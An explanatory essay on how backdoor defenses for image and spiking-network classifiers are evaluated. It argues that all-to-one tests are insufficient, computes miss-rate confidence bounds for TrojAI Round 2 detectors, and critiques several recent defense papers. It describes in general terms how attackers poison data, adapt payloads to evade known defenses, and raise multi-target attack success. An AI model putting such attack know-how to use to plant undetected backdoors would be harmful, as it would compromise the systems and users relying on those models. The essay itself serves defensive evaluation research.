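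Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defense and tries to get around it. Changing the payload is one of the easiest ways to adapt, since an attacker who already poisons data can keep the same trigger and change only the labels.

Readers also need to check the false-alarm rate, because a detector that accepts larger triggers will flag more clean models. *EX-RAY* (2021) shows this for ABS on models from Round 2 of TrojAI, whose polygon triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. Raising the maximum trigger size in ABS's search from 400 to 3,200 pixels substantially increased false positives.

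### How many models had each payload

If the 72 poisoned models in NIST's Round 2 test set were split equally by number of source classes (one, two or all), each group would have 24 models.

Suppose a detector finds all 24 models with one source class. If its true miss rate on such models is m, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − m)²⁴. This chance falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%.

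At one-sided 95% confidence, a detector with a perfect result could therefore still miss about 12% of such models. The same calculation for other numbers of models gives:

| Backdoored models, all found | Miss rate still possible | Example, if NIST split the models equally |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Round 2 test set, one source class and a polygon trigger |
| 24 | 12% | Round 2 test set, one source class |
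| 48 | 6% | Round 2 test set, one or two source classes |
| 59 | 5% | – |
| 184 | 1.6% | Round 2 training set, one source class |
| 299 | 1% | – |

The uncertainty is larger when the detector misses some models. If it finds 18 of 24, its detection rate is 75%, with a two-sided 95% confidence interval from 53% to 90%. Another detector that found 15 of the same 24 models could easily be just as good.

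The training set is the best source of extra models. These models can fairly test a trigger-inversion method if its developers didn't use them to choose its settings, but they can't fairly test a meta-classifier that was trained on them.

The equal split is an assumption, because NIST's page on the round lists the three levels but not the number of models in each. *EX-RAY* counts 276 models with polygon triggers, exactly half of the 552 poisoned models in the training set, so NIST seems to have balanced the two types of trigger. It may have balanced the source classes as well, but it would be safer to count the models in `METADATA.csv` before relying on the figure of 24.

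These limits also apply only to models like the ones tested. NIST drew the training and test models from the same distribution, so a good result is evidence only about classifiers of invented traffic signs with polygon or filter triggers. Testing more models from that distribution would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't show how well the detector handles source-specific backdoors in face recognition, for example.

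### The case for testing only all-to-one

An evaluator who tests only all-to-one backdoors can give several good reasons.

The most obvious reason to report an all-to-one score is comparability. Wu and colleagues argue that without a standard benchmark, researchers make unfair comparisons and may reach false conclusions. Abad and colleagues want the field to maintain a public list of baseline results that every new paper would report. Neither group argues for all-to-one in particular, but most existing results use it, so a new defense needs an all-to-one score to be compared with older ones. If it were tested only on an unusual five-target mapping, there would be almost no results to compare it with.

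Computing time is also a serious problem. The 2,798 successful experiments that Abad and colleagues ran took more than 170 days, or about an hour and a half each, excluding timeouts and two of the defenses. With preparation and failed runs included, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Running every attack with a second payload would have roughly doubled the computing time.

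A single run per payload wouldn't be enough. Across ten repeats of one attack, the attack success rate (ASR) after the defense fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses. Wang and colleagues study payloads with several targets, but even they tested defenses only on CIFAR-10, because Neural Cleanse needed too much computation on their two larger datasets.

All-to-one attacks also reliably reach a high ASR with little poisoned data, so when ASR falls, the evaluator can usually credit the defense. Label-specific attacks sometimes fail even without a defense. On Tiny ImageNet with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Wang and colleagues could not produce a working backdoor with several targets, even with their own optimized mapping.

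Finally, all-to-one is a useful minimum test, because a defense that can't stop the simplest backdoor isn't ready for use. Harder tests don't make it redundant, since Abad and colleagues warn that a defense that works under the worst conditions may still fail under easier ones. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the ordinary BadNets attack still had an ASR of 93.8% against a clustering-based defense.

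### Why all-to-one is not enough

These are strong arguments for including all-to-one in every evaluation, but they are much weaker as arguments for leaving other payloads out.

A paper needs only an all-to-one result to be comparable with other papers, and it can report results for other payloads in separate rows without affecting that comparison.

Limited computation restricts how many experiments evaluators can run, but they can still choose which ones. Abad and colleagues recommend a varied set of attacks over a long list of similar ones. An evaluator with enough computation for five all-to-one attacks could run four of them and give the fifth trigger an all-to-all payload, which would take about the same amount. The main exception is a detector that has to search every source–target pair, which takes much more computation when there are many classes.

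The 11 recommendations by Abad and colleagues call for different datasets, architectures and kinds of trigger, but none mentions the payload. An evaluator could follow all 11 and still test only all-to-one backdoors.

The argument from low ASR applies mostly to payloads with many targets. An attacker who wants a car to misread stop signs doesn't need the trigger to work on any other sign. In *Demon in the Variant*, contaminating about 2% of the training data was enough for an attack with one source class.

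Attackers can also make multi-target payloads more effective. Wang and colleagues grouped similar source classes together and gave each group a target that looked as different from it as possible. This raised ASR by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny ImageNet. The attacker needs a surrogate model to measure how similar the classes are, but doesn't need to know what kind of network the victim will train. On CIFAR-10 with five targets, using a surrogate with a different architecture or training method changed ASR by no more than 3.3 points.

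An attacker who cares about particular classes can set those targets by hand and use the optimization to choose the rest, but Wang and colleagues leave studying this option to future work.

The minimum-test argument is sound but limited. Passing an all-to-one test shows that a defense's assumption holds for all-to-one backdoors, but Wang and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind current defenses mostly fail for payloads with several targets. When an assumption fails for those payloads, a better all-to-one score is no reason to expect a better result against them. Of the six defenses in their white-square experiment, V&B ranked second against all-to-one and fifth against all-to-all, while SCALE-UP ranked last against all-to-one and third against all-to-all.

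A paper with only all-to-one results can still be useful, provided that it claims only to detect or remove all-to-one backdoors.

### Reading a recent defense paper

*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) is a good paper to practice on because it tests more than one payload and reports the problems that arose in those tests. It proposes a detector called TMPBD and a repair method called NDSBM.

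The detector normally checks only the most suspicious class, which suits an all-to-one backdoor. The researchers ran the all-to-all experiment on DVS128-Gesture, a collection of hand gestures recorded with a motion-sensitive camera. They trained ten models with a backdoor that moves each class to the next and compared them with ten clean models. They argue that a defender with some extra domain knowledge could adjust the detection threshold to catch all-to-all and all-to-X backdoors without knowing how many targets there are.

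Twenty models are limited evidence for this conclusion. Even if a threshold separated the two groups perfectly, the true miss rate and false-alarm rate could each be as high as 26%. If the researchers chose the threshold after seeing these models' scores, they would need new models to test it. The claim about all-to-X is also extrapolated from the two extremes, one target and every class as a target. Fine-Pruning shows the risk, since it did well at both extremes on CIFAR-10 but badly in between.

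The repair method reduced the all-to-all ASR from 63.9% to 16.0%, but the attack was already weak, and its ASR varied by about 15 points either way. The paper reports that doubling the poisoning rate cut the ASR to 11.8%, and that an attack with a changing trigger failed completely. More poisoned data should normally make a backdoor stronger, so the researchers' adaptation of the all-to-one attack was probably unstable. An attacker with a more stable version might plant a backdoor that is harder to remove.

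The paper treats the attack's weakness as a point in the detector's favor, which is reasonable because a weak backdoor may leave fewer traces to find. The weakness does not support the repair method, because a weak backdoor may also be easier to remove than a strong one.

| What a reader might conclude | What the evidence supports | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works for any number of targets | Its standard form is designed for all-to-one; with a calibrated threshold, it may separate all-to-all models from clean ones on one gesture dataset | New models with two, five and all classes as targets, using a threshold fixed in advance |
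| The repair method removes all-to-all backdoors | It reduces the ASR of a weak all-to-all backdoor by three quarters on one dataset | A stronger all-to-all attack, a weakened all-to-one attack for comparison, and accuracy on triggered gestures |
| Both methods handle label-specific payloads | They show some promise against all-to-all | Source-specific backdoors |

The most important missing test is the source-specific one, because neither the all-to-one nor the all-to-all experiment can substitute for it. It is also practical, since *T-Backdoor* has planted source-specific backdoors in spiking networks.

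The detector's performance on a source-specific backdoor is hard to predict. Such a backdoor has only one target class, which suits a method that checks the most suspicious class. But that class may look much less suspicious if the trigger works on inputs from only a few of the other classes.

In other papers, the main question is what the defender knows. The basic method in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) can't identify an all-to-all attack on its own. The paper proposes either supplying the all-to-all mapping or using a variant, NT-PGBD, that doesn't need a target class. A good result with the mapping supplied would apply only to a defender who already knows the payload. For a defender with an unfamiliar model, the NT-PGBD result is more relevant. The paper also suggests that its trigger-reconstruction step could recognize an all-to-all attack. Supporting a claim about unknown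 payloads would require testing the whole process, starting with a model whose payload the method has to identify.

A paper can also cover both payloads and still report only a pooled score. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) evaluates detectors on TrojAI and notes that the models include both universal (all-to-one) and label-specific backdoors. It reports each method's accuracy and average scanning time. High accuracy on a round with both payloads is better evidence than the same accuracy on an all-to-one test, but the detector could still be much weaker on one payload. For Round 2, splitting the existing verdicts by number of source classes would show whether it is.
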